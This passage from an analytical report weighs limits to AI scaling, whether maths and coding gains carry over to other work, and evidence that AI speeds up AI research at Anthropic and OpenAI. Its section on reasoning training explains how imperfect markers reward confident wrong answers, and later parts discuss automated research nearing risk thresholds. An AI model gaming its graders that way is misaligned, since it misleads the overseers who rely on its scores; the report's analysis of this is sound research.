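Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips next. The wide ranges in its estimates have a limited effect on the timing, because training compute that grows fourfold a year grows tenfold in 20 months. If a network of sites could power a training run only 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's, the trend would hit that limit in early 2028. If it could power one 100,000 times the size, the limit would come in mid-2031. This hundredfold difference moves the date by a little over three years, though 2030 falls within that period.

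Estimates vary most for data. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of distinct text and should grow by half by 2030, while training sets have been growing 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI thought that images, video and audio might triple the supply, and that AI-written text could add much more. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that natural text will run out around 2027–2029, just as training compute starts growing three to four times more slowly. It would then take 20 to 25 years to repeat the scaling of the six or so years after ChatGPT's release. Both views could be right if video and AI-written text are good substitutes for human writing, but nobody has shown that they are for subjects where a program can't check the answers.

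### Growth in 2026

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* collects the group's measurements of the build-up. By November 2026 it gave these growth rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold (doubling every seven months) |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |

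Developers often keep the size of their training runs secret, but these figures narrow the range of possible sizes. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year. At that rate, OpenAI's spending would buy roughly 3.9 times as much compute each year as the year before, and Anthropic's 5.2 times as much. So the fourfold trend has probably held for the leading developers' total compute.

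The growth in computing power may not have continued for training. Developers divide their compute between training, experiments and serving customers, and in May 2026 Epoch AI found that customer demand was growing much faster than supply. More efficient chips ease the shortage, since the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. But a company that has to turn customers away will hesitate to reserve its best data centre for a long training run. The 10,000-fold run would slip from late 2029 to the end of 2030 if training runs grew only as fast as the largest data centre, and to 2033 if they grew only as fast as chip sales.

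The developers' compute can't keep growing faster than chip sales either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share grows 1.6-fold a year and reaches 100% during 2028. Google, Meta and others want chips too, so the three companies would have to slow down earlier unless chip production sped up. This limit is closer than the ones Epoch AI calculated in 2024.

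Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger data centres take longer to build. xAI finished Colossus, which draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Sites of more than a gigawatt usually take years, and Meta's Hyperion is due to take four to five. With long lead times, a company has to pay for its next data centre before it knows whether customers want the models from the last one. The argument is sensible, but the record for the largest site was still doubling every seven months in June 2026.

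### Reasoning training catches up

Reasoning training has a separate limit, because the compute used for it can grow faster than total training compute only until it makes up most of that total. Hobbs and colleagues expected this to happen in about 2026, but they give two very different growth rates for reasoning training. The rate in their text is tenfold a year. The rate in the note under their chart, which comes from Epoch AI, is tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3, or a thousandfold a year.

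The time to catch up depends on the rate and on the starting share. If total training compute grows fourfold a year and reasoning training grows g-fold, then

years to catch up = log(1 / starting share) / log(g / 4)

| Starting share of training compute | Tenfold a year | Tenfold every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 years | 10 months |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 5 months |

If reasoning training used 1% of all training compute when o3 was released in April 2025 and grew at the faster rate, it would catch up in early 2026, which matches the study's date. If it grew tenfold a year, it would have needed about a fifth of all training compute in April 2025 to catch up by the end of 2026. The study's date therefore probably comes from the chart, whose curve extends a single jump between two models from one company. The study calls the curve illustrative.

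Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted from this limit that the doubling time for horizons would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth since 2024 largely to reasoning training. One reader replied that the 80% horizons had already returned to their earlier slope after o3. But by November, the reported doubling time was still 3.6 months. Either reasoning training had not yet reached the limit, or other improvements had made up for it. The prediction could still come true in 2027.

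### Better algorithms as a substitute

The same post points out that AI companies made faster progress in 2024 and 2025 without increasing compute any faster than before. Horizons grew about tenfold a year, while compute grew three- to fourfold. That suggests better methods can partly make up for slower growth in compute.

In language modelling, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has halved every eight months, which is equivalent to getting 2.8 times more out of each chip every year. Developers achieved this partly through mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into specialised parts and runs only the relevant ones for each task. The rate varies between fields. In image classification, the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving only every 15 months.

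Multiplying the two growth rates gives effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. The fourfold trend and the 2.8-fold gain from algorithms make about 11-fold growth a year. Suppose that progress depends on the number of tenfold increases in effective compute, as the scaling laws imply, and that algorithms keep improving at the old rate. A slowdown in compute then has these effects on a doubling time of seven months:

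| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in effective compute | Pace of progress | Doubling time becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (past trend) | 11-fold | 100% | 7 months |
| 2.5-fold (as chip sales) | 7-fold | 81% | 8.7 months |
| 1.3-fold (flat spending, better chips) | 3.7-fold | 54% | 13 months |
| None | 2.8-fold | 43% | 16 months |

A chip shortage like the one in the second row would be hard to notice in METR's data. Flat spending would be easier to notice and would look much like the Slows projection, in which the third and fourth doublings take 12 and 15 months.

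The last two rows are probably too optimistic. If algorithms supplied only 5–40% of past gains, as estimated, the pace without any growth in compute would be below 43%. It would fall further if researchers need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms, but the study's sources disagree on whether they do. The discoveries of 2024 and 2025 don't settle that question, because researchers made them while their compute was still growing fast.

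### Money could run out first

Enough money can ease several of the other limits. Epoch AI expected power equipment for a training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips, and thought that new gas or solar plants could supply far more electricity within three to five years of a decision to build. A run in 2030 would require that decision by 2027. The expansion would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI did not analyse in depth whether anyone would pay for it.

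According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year from an annual rate of $40 billion, it would reach $640 billion a year in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion, about 2% of the world's economic output, in late 2029. Even at 2.8-fold growth a year, the historical rate for the cost of training, Anthropic would be spending almost $900 billion a year by late 2029. Customers would pay for part of this, because the total includes the cost of serving them. But the growth in spending almost certainly has to slow before 2030.

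OpenAI shows how much depends on outside funding. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about two dollars for each one it earned. Revenue that nearly triples every year could keep up with training costs that rise 2.8-fold. By the end of November, though, OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised. (OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.)

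Much of the industry's money is now borrowed. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, Reuters (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Such financing makes trouble at one firm more likely to spread to others.

The OECD's economists model such a shock in their December 2026 outlook. Their main projection is that the world economy will grow by 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026) reports a downside case in which growth is 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 lower in 2028. That case combines a fall in share prices with persistently high energy prices,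 so the figures don't isolate the effect of an AI crash.

*全球经济面临哪些AI风险* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a Bloomberg simulation that comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. In the simulation, American shares fall by 20%, uncertainty jumps, borrowing costs rise and data-centre investment pauses. World output is then 1.3%, or about $1.6 trillion, lower in the first year, and American growth almost stops.

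A crash would affect AI development by making finance more expensive. 冯 reports that the OECD expects disappointing profits could lower share prices and raise borrowing costs, so that companies delay or cancel data centres and have less compute later. Fast-improving hardware adds to the risk. The newest AI chips deliver 49% more computing per dollar each year, or about 3.3 times as much after three years. Companies that borrowed against older chips may find that lenders no longer accept those chips as security.

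If spending then stayed flat, the pace of progress would fall by almost half, which is how Continues would turn into Slows. But builders would probably finish many of the sites already under construction, so a crash in 2027 might not affect the largest training runs until 2028 or 2029, and a crash in 2029 would hardly affect the models of 2030. Progress is also already faster than the study assumed, so the same proportional cut would lengthen METR's latest doubling time from 3.6 months to 6.7, about the rate in the study's Continues projection.

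Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, took the opposite view. It argued that investment, compute, data, hardware and energy would all probably keep growing exponentially to 2030. It named a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, so it disagrees with the pessimists about how likely a crash is. The best evidence for its view is that customers want more AI than the data centres can supply, whereas earlier bubbles left railways and cables unused. Demand also has room to grow. Xinhua reports the OECD's finding that fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and that most firms with AI have yet to reorganise their work around it. But unmet demand at today's prices doesn't prove that customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the next data centre, and OpenAI's losses suggest that so far they don't.

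## Whether gains in maths and coding carry over to other work

Reasoning training has helped AI most in mathematics and programming, but most paid work is in neither field. Customers will pay for the next data centres only if AI is useful to them. If these skills don't carry over to work that software can't check, AI progress could follow the Continues scenario in programming but the Slows scenario in the rest of the economy.

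### Why a reliable marker matters

Reasoning training rewards a model's successful attempts at a problem, so something has to mark them. The marker has to be cheap, since a model may need thousands of attempts. It also has to be accurate, above all on hard problems. Suppose a model gets a difficult task right 1% of the time, and the marker passes every right answer along with 5% of the wrong ones. The share of passed answers that are right is then

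0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

When a model is rarely right, an imperfect marker can give five out of six rewards to mistakes. Random marking errors would largely average out over enough attempts, but markers tend to pass the same kinds of wrong answer each time, such as confidently written ones, and the model learns to produce those. If the model were right half the time, 95% of the passed answers would be right, so an imperfect marker is better at improving existing skills than at teaching new ones.

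A proof checker almost never passes a wrong answer, and a good set of software tests rarely does. Most work has no comparable check. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Human experts can mark such work, but slowly. Another AI model can mark it cheaply against a list of criteria, but it is easier to fool.

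Evidence from 2025 was mixed. Hobbs and colleagues cite a test of precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing and industrial engineering. Expert graders rated the leading AI's work as equal to or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time. Software could not have graded most of these tasks, so AI was useful beyond mathematics and code, though this may be due more to pretraining than to reasoning training.

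However, AI reasoned much worse in languages with little training data. A sum has the same answer in every language, so the skill failed to transfer even where the answer could be checked. AI could also handle software tasks 76 times longer than the tasks it could do by clicking and typing on a screen, although both are digital.

The consequences differ between the scenarios:

| Scenario | If skills carry over | If they don't |
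|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Hard to sustain, because gains in mathematics and coding would lift other abilities | Other abilities could stay near their 2025 level while mathematics and coding advance |
| Slows | Would require a shortage of chips, money or ideas | Likely for most office work, since each field would need its own training material |
| Continues | AI could take on month-long digital projects in many professions | AI could do so in software and a few similar fields, and elsewhere only if developers paid to train it field by field |
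| Accelerates | AI could choose research directions as well as run the experiments | People would still choose the directions, which would limit the speed-up |

### Famous problems in mathematics

Hobbs and colleagues wrote that AI lagged behind people in creativity and in solving problems unlike those in its training data. This is no longer true in mathematics, where AI has disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances and, according to Todd, solved hundreds of other problems.

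In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, a September 2026 opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued that AI's mathematical results that summer were less novel than they looked. That worry is reasonable for some results, because a model trained on most of the literature can reproduce a forgotten argument that looks new. It is harder to apply to the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to settle for decades.

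Models train mostly on problems with known answers, so proving a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove shows that they can solve problems much harder and more original than those they trained on. This is strong evidence against the view that they only memorise examples and fill in the gaps. But proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check. A model can try thousands of approaches to a theorem and discard the failures, while a head teacher reorganising a school can't, so the proofs are weaker evidence that the skill carries over to that kind of work.

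When a model proves a famous conjecture, somebody else has already found the question worth asking. The OECD's creativity scale assesses five things: value, novelty, adaptability, intentionality and the ability to judge one's own work. The new proofs deserve top marks for value and novelty, but they are weak evidence of the ability to judge one's own work, since the model can use a proof checker to find out whether it has succeeded.

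An AI system can excel in one field without being useful in others. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had also learned by reinforcement learning, played moves in the board game Go that commentators called creative and unlike a human's, but it could do nothing else. The comparison with today's language models is inexact, because they use the same parameters for a proof and for a letter to a client, so better reasoning in one could improve the other.

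### Tasks that call for judgement

METR tested this more directly in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement alongside longer software tasks. In one task, a model had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

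The newest models came closer on the first task, designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR rated models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is in tension with the finding that no design was useful, though presumably a design can be competent and still not be worth a research team's time.

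Moving from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year is fast progress on work that no program can mark. This counts against the idea that AI improves only where a program can check the answers, but it doesn't show that reasoning training caused the improvement. The newer models also had other kinds of training, and Anthropic could have trained them specifically for research design.

The philosophy result is harder to interpret because philosophers disagree about which arguments are good. A model that scores arguments differently from METR's human markers may have poor judgement or just different judgement. Both results also come from very few tasks. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks requiring judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (Faisal), and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

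In the same article, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. Naam calls the usual preference for tasks with clear answers a form of selection bias, since it leaves out the messiness of real work even within computer science. If benchmarks and training both favour checkable tasks, benchmark scores will overstate progress in everything else.

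### Open-ended work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published results from AI agents doing real research tasks given to them by employees. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running finished models).

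The difference between those last two figures is hard to explain by checkability alone. A program can test whether inference code is correct and fast, so developers should be able to train models to write it, yet the agents did badly. Perhaps such work depends on knowing a large, changing body of code and the quirks of particular chips, or perhaps employees describe these tasks less fully. In either case, some of the gap between benchmarks and workplaces comes from missing context, and better access to a company's documents might narrow it without any advance in reasoning.

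People at OpenAI also still make most of the judgements, including setting priorities and deciding which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, an article by 龙 for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, reports OpenAI figures in which decisions about what to do, or whether to continue, make up only a tiny share of the text its agents produce. That small share is limited evidence that the agents lack judgement, because researchers may simply prefer to make those decisions themselves, and a decision takes fewer words than a program.

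### Agency and self-monitoring

In 2025, AI systems were much worse than people at monitoring and correcting their own reasoning while pursuing a goal, which limited how long they could work alone. They have since largely overcome this limit in software. To finish a task that takes a person a week, a model has to divide it into steps, notice mistakes and fix them.

Some of that self-monitoring comes from the tools, though. When a programmer's test fails, the error message shows that something is wrong and often where. An agent writing a policy paper gets no such message, so it has to notice on its own that its argument rests on a misread statistic. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the one test in its analysis where models work without external tools, which is compatible with this explanation.

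Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to make self-monitoring more general. Developers can train models to express the right degree of uncertainty. This training still needs questions with known answers, but the questions can come from any subject. Developers can also have several agents check one another's work, which catches careless errors more easily than shared misconceptions because copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots.

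### Memory and continual learning

Continual learning is less obviously connected to checkable answers. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once the developer releases it. To retain information about a customer or a past mistake, the system saves notes, retrieves the relevant ones and places them in the context window, which is the text a model can use at once. Developers have enlarged context windows and improved retrieval.

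Notes work well for facts, such as a client's tax year, but less well for skills. A new accountant who reads a predecessor's notes still makes beginner's mistakes for months, because the notes leave out much of what the predecessor learned. Updating a model's parameters during use could store such skills, but it may damage the model's existing knowledge. The system would also have to work out which of its actions were good, with little clear feedback on the job. Reasoning training uses thousands of marked attempts, whereas people learn from a handful of successes and failures.

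The achievements of 2026 are poor evidence about AI's weakness at learning on the job. METR's agents start each attempt at a task afresh, so a longer time horizon doesn't show that an agent would be better at its fiftieth task than at its first. A mathematical proof can take enormous effort without requiring lasting knowledge of a workplace. Developers release updated models every few months, much like the frequent retraining in the Continues scenario. This keeps the models' general knowledge fairly current, but it doesn't teach them how a particular hospital runs its wards.

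Poor memory also holds back social skills. The OECD's scale for social interaction includes social memory and a stable identity as well as reading emotions, so a system that charms a customer but forgets a quarrel with them within days would score badly. Social skills are also hard to grade automatically, because a program can't easily judge whether someone handled a tense meeting well. Given both difficulties, AI has probably improved more slowly at social interaction in groups than at mathematics.

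### Robots and driverless cars

Physical work lagged furthest behind in 2025. Hobbs and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good data and to robots' difficulty with unfamiliar surroundings and long sequences of actions. They see reasons for hope in the falling price of robot parts and in large models that combine vision with language, which were helping robots interpret visual input.

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed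 and placed them in the matching containers. One model followed the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time.

The trial is a real advance because it is harder to succeed in a working factory than in a laboratory. But DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the trial ran or whether the robot kept up with the production line. If the robot made 25 attempts and succeeded in 24, its true success rate could be as low as about 80%. Even a true rate of 96% would leave someone to deal with 20 failures in a shift of 500 tasks.

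Laboratory results were more uneven. DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports three of the larger improvements:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
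| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

Progress is fast, but a robot that sweeps up successfully half the time isn't yet much use as a cleaner. The OECD's experts assign a level only when performance is consistent and reliable, so they might well leave robots at level 2 for now.

Driverless cars have by far the longest record of operating in public. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has found in its own analyses that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Yet in December 2025 it recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses.

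Waymo's cars can drive very well in ordinary traffic and still misread a scene that a human driver would understand at once. Their skill shows that AI can learn a demanding physical job in changing surroundings. But it came from years of work on driving alone, so it isn't evidence that progress in maths or coding helps with such jobs.

### The digital-only variant

In the digital-only variant of the Continues scenario, AI advances at digital work while robots and vision stay at their 2024 levels. That still describes the biggest gap in AI's abilities fairly well. Models can solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not, while the best robots are sorting brackets and learning to use a dustpan. The gap may not last as long as the variant assumes, given how quickly robots improved in 2026.

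The digital-only variant is less accurate about desk work. It puts AI at level 4 for metacognition, creativity and memory, as if all digital abilities advanced together. The results from METR and OpenAI suggest a second gap, within digital work, between well-specified tasks and those that need judgement or local knowledge. A law firm that relied on this variant would expect AI to run a case as well as it drafts a contract. A mixture of the digital-only, forgetful and narrow-tool variants would fit late 2026 better than any one of them.

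### What would settle the question

Only a developer could run the cleanest test, which would take two copies of a pretrained model and give one ten times more reasoning training, using only mathematics and code. Experts would then compare the copies' lesson plans, research proposals or handling of a complaint, without knowing which copy had produced which. If the copy with more training did clearly better on these tasks, the skills would have carried over. If it did better only at mathematics and code, improvement elsewhere would have to come from other training, which developers would need to pay for separately in each field.

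Outsiders can compare growth rates instead. If AI's time horizon on workplace tasks is 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, as Naam's comparison for OpenAI suggests, the gap is about five doublings. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, workplace tasks would reach today's benchmark level in 18 months, so even a very large gap would mean only a modest delay. If workplace horizons doubled only half as fast, the gap would triple within a year. METR or a developer could detect this by testing each new generation of models on the same varied set of real tasks, marked by people. Equal growth could still come from separate training in each field, but the cause would matter much less than the pace to a government planning for 2030.

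## Whether AI speeds up AI research

AI research combines tasks that have clear answers with decisions that call for judgement. It is the one kind of work in which better AI could speed up AI progress. The main measurements available to Hobbs and colleagues came from trials with programmers, which gave conflicting results on whether AI helped.

### Trials with programmers

In two of the trials, developers worked 26% and 30% faster with AI. In a third, which Joel Becker and colleagues ran for METR, experienced developers were slower with AI. According to the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, they took 19% longer over their tasks, although they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time and experts had forecast a saving of 38–39%. The developers also believed that AI had sped them up.

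Differences in the people, the work and the tools probably explain most of the disagreement. Becker's developers worked on open-source projects they already knew, so they had little use for an assistant that explains unfamiliar code. The AI of early 2025 also made enough mistakes that correcting its code could take longer than writing the code by hand. The choice of measure also affects the result, since a trial that counts finished pieces of work can show a gain simply because developers with AI split their work into smaller pieces.

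METR began a follow-up trial but couldn't complete it. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models sped developers up materially, but that the method had become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many developers would no longer work without AI, and warns against posts that quote the abandoned trial as proof of an 18% gain.

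The missing tasks can hide a large speed-up. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer leaves the first half out of the trial because they refuse to do those tasks without AI, the trial will show no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. This may be partly because AI makes it worthwhile to do minor jobs that people used to skip. Respondents also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, around the time the developers in Becker's trial were overestimating how much AI helped them. METR staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

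### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Programming is only part of AI research, so measurements inside a developer of frontier models are more relevant. Anthropic has published several, including the share of its code that Claude writes. The Next Web reported this share in June 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Infobae reported in October that a securities filing put it above 90% for September. The share doesn't measure how much time Anthropic saves, because engineers still direct and review the work, and deciding which experiment to run produces hardly any code.

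Engineers at Anthropic are also producing more code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae puts the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level. If Anthropic counted code the same way both times, the amount rose more than fivefold in one quarter, far more than its research is thought to have sped up.

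Quality is a further problem. A March entry in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Even so, METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents more than double an Anthropic researcher's output. This can hold even if not all the extra code is valuable. As an illustration, if a researcher's output grew only with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would double it.

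Anthropic's most ambitious measure covers research as a whole. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages of July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy, with 378 categories at the lowest level.
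2. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
3. A separate Claude model rated each on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but more than 90% of it was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

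The 26% measures how Anthropic divides its work between people and Claude. It doesn't measure how fast the work gets done or show whether Claude leads the tasks that matter most. The rise since February may also overstate the change. A task counts only once Claude goes from collaborating on it to leading it, so a small improvement can make many tasks count at once. Because Claude rated its own share, an independent check would be more useful than a more precise figure.

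Anthropic came closer to testing judgement by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is quick progress on the skill that Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about most. But the researcher may have chosen badly in many of these moments, and a model can improve on a bad choice without being a good researcher.

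### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on speed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on staffing, training compute, AI use and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models.

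METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given other uncertainties, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

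Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The company's incentives are mixed, since its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down while it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

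METR's inside access corrected a misleading impression. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. This factor compares research with AI to research without it, whereas METR's 1.9 compares the pace of progress with the past. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

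The redactions leave room for other explanations of the public data. The blogger nostalgebraist offered one in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts begun that year. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have been late to benefit from large-scale reasoning training, in which case AI doing research would explain less of its acceleration.

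This explanation fits two other results. METR's factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and the doubling time for software horizons has stayed near 3.6 months since 2024. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason the pace is still high. The redacted material may contain good grounds for that view.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's larger Mythos models caused a single jump in scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the unreleased models' scores rule this out, because they kept rising quickly after the jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. In that case, progress would still have accelerated, but by less.

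AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic substantially. The evidence that it has sped up the industry's progress is weaker and comes mainly from well-specified tasks.

### The limit set by unaided work

If AI can write code ten times faster than people, it may seem odd that progress has only doubled. Part of the reason is that the work AI doesn't speed up takes as long as before. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this:

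overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Here s is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes half of a ten-hour project ten times faster, that half shrinks from five hours to half an hour. The other five hours remain, so the project takes 5.5 hours, which is only about 1.8 times faster overall.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part becomes ten times faster | If it takes no time at all |
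|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The last column rises slowly at first and then very fast. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit from 10 to 100, so a company could automate most of its research with modest results and then speed up suddenly as AI took over the last few tasks. Those last tasks are likely to be the important ones. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

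The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice they adapt, for example by running many cheap tests instead of deliberating over one expensive test, and this can raise the gain above the formula's figure. Having to check AI's work reduces the gain, since each automated task creates a little new work for people.

### Experiments need compute

Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and the chips for those experiments are scarce. Given these limits, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace implies about researchers' own speed.

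She begins with the point that AI sped up only the improvement of algorithms, not the growth of training compute. If algorithms normally supply a share a of progress, and they now improve m times as fast, the new pace is

(1 − a) + a × m

For the overall pace of AI progress to double, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of m = (1 + a) / a, where a is the share of normal progress that algorithms supply. That factor is 3 if algorithms supply half of normal progress and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds, in line with Cotra's own estimate of 2.5–3. She uses 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's role.

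She next assumes that researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. Without extra compute, doubling the rate of discovery would then take four times as much work, and tripling it would take nine times as much. Because the easiest discoveries are made first, she raises her estimate for today to about ten times as much work, as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days to work for every actual day.

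Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which is surprisingly close. The agreement is weak support, because people are bad at judging their own gains from AI. METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for this reason in a May review, and also for its small sample and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026).

A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with the 26% figure. Even if the work Claude leads took no time, the remaining 74% would have to go 7.4 times faster for the whole to go ten times faster. That seems a lot for work that people still do or share. The two figures could both be right if Claude's 26% used to take a much larger share of researchers' time, but Anthropic's estimate doesn't show this.

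The result depends most on a, the share of progress that comes from algorithms. Hobbs and colleagues cite a range of 5% to 40%. At 40%, m is 3.5 and researchers would need to work about 12 times as fast. At 5%, m is 21 and they would need to work 441 times as fast, which is absurd. So either algorithms supply far more than 5% of progress, or AI didn't cause most of the acceleration.

The pace of progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as evidence against the most extreme view of scarce compute, that extra research work hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson finds a milder version more plausible, in which compute caps progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that.

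He adds that compute would matter more if many new algorithms work only in very large models. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

### From a speed-up to acceleration

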